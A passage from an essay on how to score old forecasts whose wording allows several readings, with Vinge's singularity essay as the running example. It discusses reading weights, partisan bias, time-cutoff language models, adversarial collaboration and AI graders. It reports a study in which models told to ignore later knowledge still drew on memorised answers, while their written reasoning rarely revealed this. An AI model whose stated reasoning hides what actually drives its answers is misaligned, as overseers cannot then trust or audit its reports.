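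If the weights are the scorer's probabilities for what informed readers understood, a result of 0.35 is the author's expected score, given uncertainty about which reading is correct. It doesn't mean that the forecast was 35% right, since the forecast doesn't score 0.35 under any of the readings.

While a reading is still open, the combined score can only be given as a range. If the deadline for translation without human help hadn't passed yet, the first scorer could say only that the final score would be between 0.35 and 0.95. Averaging just the other two readings would be misleading because it would ignore the one with most of the weight.

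### Partisans can set weights too

The obvious objection is that people would just argue about the weights instead of the readings. A defender who can no longer choose the reading that came true can give it a weight of 0.9.

There is good evidence that people do this without meaning to. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, gave ambiguous statutes to more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. In one case a drug dealer offered to swap a gun for cocaine, and the students decided whether he had "used" the gun. They said which side they wanted to win and then, setting that preference aside, which side's reading fitted the statute better.

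The students couldn't set aside their preferences about the outcome. In a case about how much of a criminal statute the word "knowingly" covered, the share who chose the defendant's reading ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on whom they wanted to win. When asked what the drafters had intended, students still gave answers that closely followed their own wishes. But when Farnsworth and colleagues asked which reading *ordinary readers* would prefer, between 57% and 63% chose the defendant's, whatever result they wanted. That question had its largest effect in this case, and in others it only reduced the bias.

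A scorer setting weights should therefore ask what an informed reader in 1993 would have taken Vinge to be saying, rather than what Vinge meant or which reading seems best. The experiment doesn't show that the scorer's answers will be correct, because the students were guessing about ordinary readers and could all have been wrong. Unlike the students, scorers of Vinge can look up what Hanson and others wrote at the time.

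It also helps to publish the weight at which the verdict changes. In the translation example, with the weight on routine documents held at 0.1, the author's score reaches 0.5 if the draft reading gets a weight of at least 0.45. A reader who distrusts both scorers can then ask whether the evidence from 2005 supports a weight that high, which is a much narrower question than whether the author was right.

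### Can anyone read without knowing the outcome?

Someone who didn't know what had happened couldn't bias the weights given to the three readings towards it. People in 2026 already know about ChatGPT, but a scorer might hope to avoid this bias by telling a language model to ignore everything after a certain date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and more than 400 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Without special instructions, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended, because they had probably seen the answers. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so a scorer who checked it for leaks would have found almost nothing.

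The later questions might have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this with questions from late 2024, whose answers one DeepSeek model had probably seen in training and GPT-5.1 hadn't. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better), though the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. This compares only one pair of models, but it suggests that DeepSeek's advantage came from remembering answers.

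The cleaner solution is to use a model trained only on text no later than the one it is reading. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and no knowledge of the First World War or anything since. AI risk texts need models with later training cutoffs. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses ChronoGPT, a family of models with a separate version for each year-end cutoff from 1999 to 2024. The 2007 version could read Yudkowsky's essay on wishes with no knowledge of GPT-4, but even the earliest version's cutoff is six years too late for Vinge's essay.

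These models have only about 1.5 billion parameters and may miss things an informed person would have noticed. A deeper problem is that a model's answers don't establish what people of its period believed. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Time Machine Experiments*, where they had people talk to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930. A scorer could reasonably use ChronoGPT to suggest readings nobody had thought of, but shouldn't let it set the weights.

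It is also hard to tell whether a model's answers come from memorized outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date and asked whether the US economy had grown strongly in that quarter. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, some models with no access to most of the answers still reached about 0.64, apparently because they associated certain eras with growth. A score above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show hindsight in a modern model, so testers have to compare it with the score of a model that couldn't have seen the answers.

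### Putting opponents on the same team

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for each side. For old texts, an admirer and a critic of the author could together list the readings and set their weights, with a neutral person to break ties.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than usual, mainly because the two sides had to argue about methods at the start. But conflicts were mostly minor, and 27 of the scholars would do it again. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results. The same approach would work for scoring. One person would assign weights to the readings,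 and another would check each reading against events without having seen the weights.

About 34% of the scholars said somebody had changed their beliefs, but none said the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own. Isch and colleagues heard only from people whose projects were published or close to it, so the full picture is probably less encouraging. But the adversaries' own opinions may not matter much. The rest of us might change our views even if they don't, a point made in Nautilus about a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness.

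These projects work partly because nobody knows the result yet, an advantage that old texts lack. The two sides could still come close by choosing a forecast whose deadline hasn't passed. For example, admirers and critics of Vinge could agree on readings and weights today, then score his forecast at the end of 2030.

### Language models as graders

Once someone has fixed the readings, checking them against events is tedious work that language models can do fairly well. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web and resolve 1,499 questions about late 2025, all with written resolution criteria. An expert rechecked 100 of the resolutions, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors.

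Two of those errors are especially relevant to scoring old essays. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, but the agents gave two of them a Yes or No. Bosse and colleagues found that their main model was biased against annulling. A grader with the same bias would give firm verdicts on old essays that are too vague to support them.

Without written criteria, the results are much less reliable. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had GPT-5.1 grade commenters in 930 discussions from December 2015 on a forum for programmers, which took about an hour and cost about $58. His instructions covered finding out what happened and grading the commenters, but omitted the first half of scoring, which is to establish what they had predicted. As a result, one commenter in the project's *Hall of Fame* got an A+ for being "clear-eyed"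 about the complexity of a programming language, which is praise for an opinion rather than a score for a forecast.

Studies that compare models with human graders disagree about how well they match:

- In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people graded the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events without knowing which model had written it or what grade the AI judge had given. On a scale of 1 to 5, the human and AI grades differed by 0.42 on average.
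- In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers regraded 60 written forecasts about science. The AI judge was off by only 0.75 points out of 10 on average, but the correlation with the human grades was just 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The AI was also slightly more generous.

Two sets of scores can differ little on average and still correlate weakly. If nearly every forecast deserves about a 6, a judge who always gives a 6 will usually be close but can't tell a good forecast from a bad one. Scorers care mostly about that distinction, so the correlation is more useful than the average difference.

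A second AI judge is a limited check on the first. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), replacing the judge raised one forecasting system's success rate from 76% to 82% and lowered another's from 53% to 50%, though technical failures may explain some of the change. The paper also notes that two judges can agree because they share a bias.

### Should vagueness cost the author something?

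Averaging seems to give vague writers too much credit. Suppose one author makes a clear forecast that turns out half right, and another writes a sentence that could equally well mean something true or something false. Both get 0.5, even though only the clear forecast gave people something to act on.

A scorer could subtract a penalty that grows with the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Subtracting a quarter of the gap would cut the translation forecast from 0.35 to 0.10, or from 0.55 to 0.30. But nothing justifies a quarter over a tenth or a half, so a partisan could pick whichever fraction gives the result they want. The penalty also hides the difference between being vague and being wrong. An author who scores 0.10 might have been clear and nearly always wrong, or vague and sometimes right, and a reader deciding whom to trust would want to know which. It is better to report the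 range next to the average and let a wide range count openly against the author. If evidence from the time doesn't favor any one reading, following Lewiński's advice to leave the passage out of the tally is safer than using any average.

Some ambiguity isn't the author's fault, because a phrase that was clear in 1993 may have become unclear as technology developed in a way that nobody had considered. Authors should lose credit only for ambiguity that a careful reader could have noticed at the time. Vinge can fairly lose credit for using "the singularity" in a way that Bostrom couldn't interpret precisely in 1998, but not for failing to say whether a chatbot would count.
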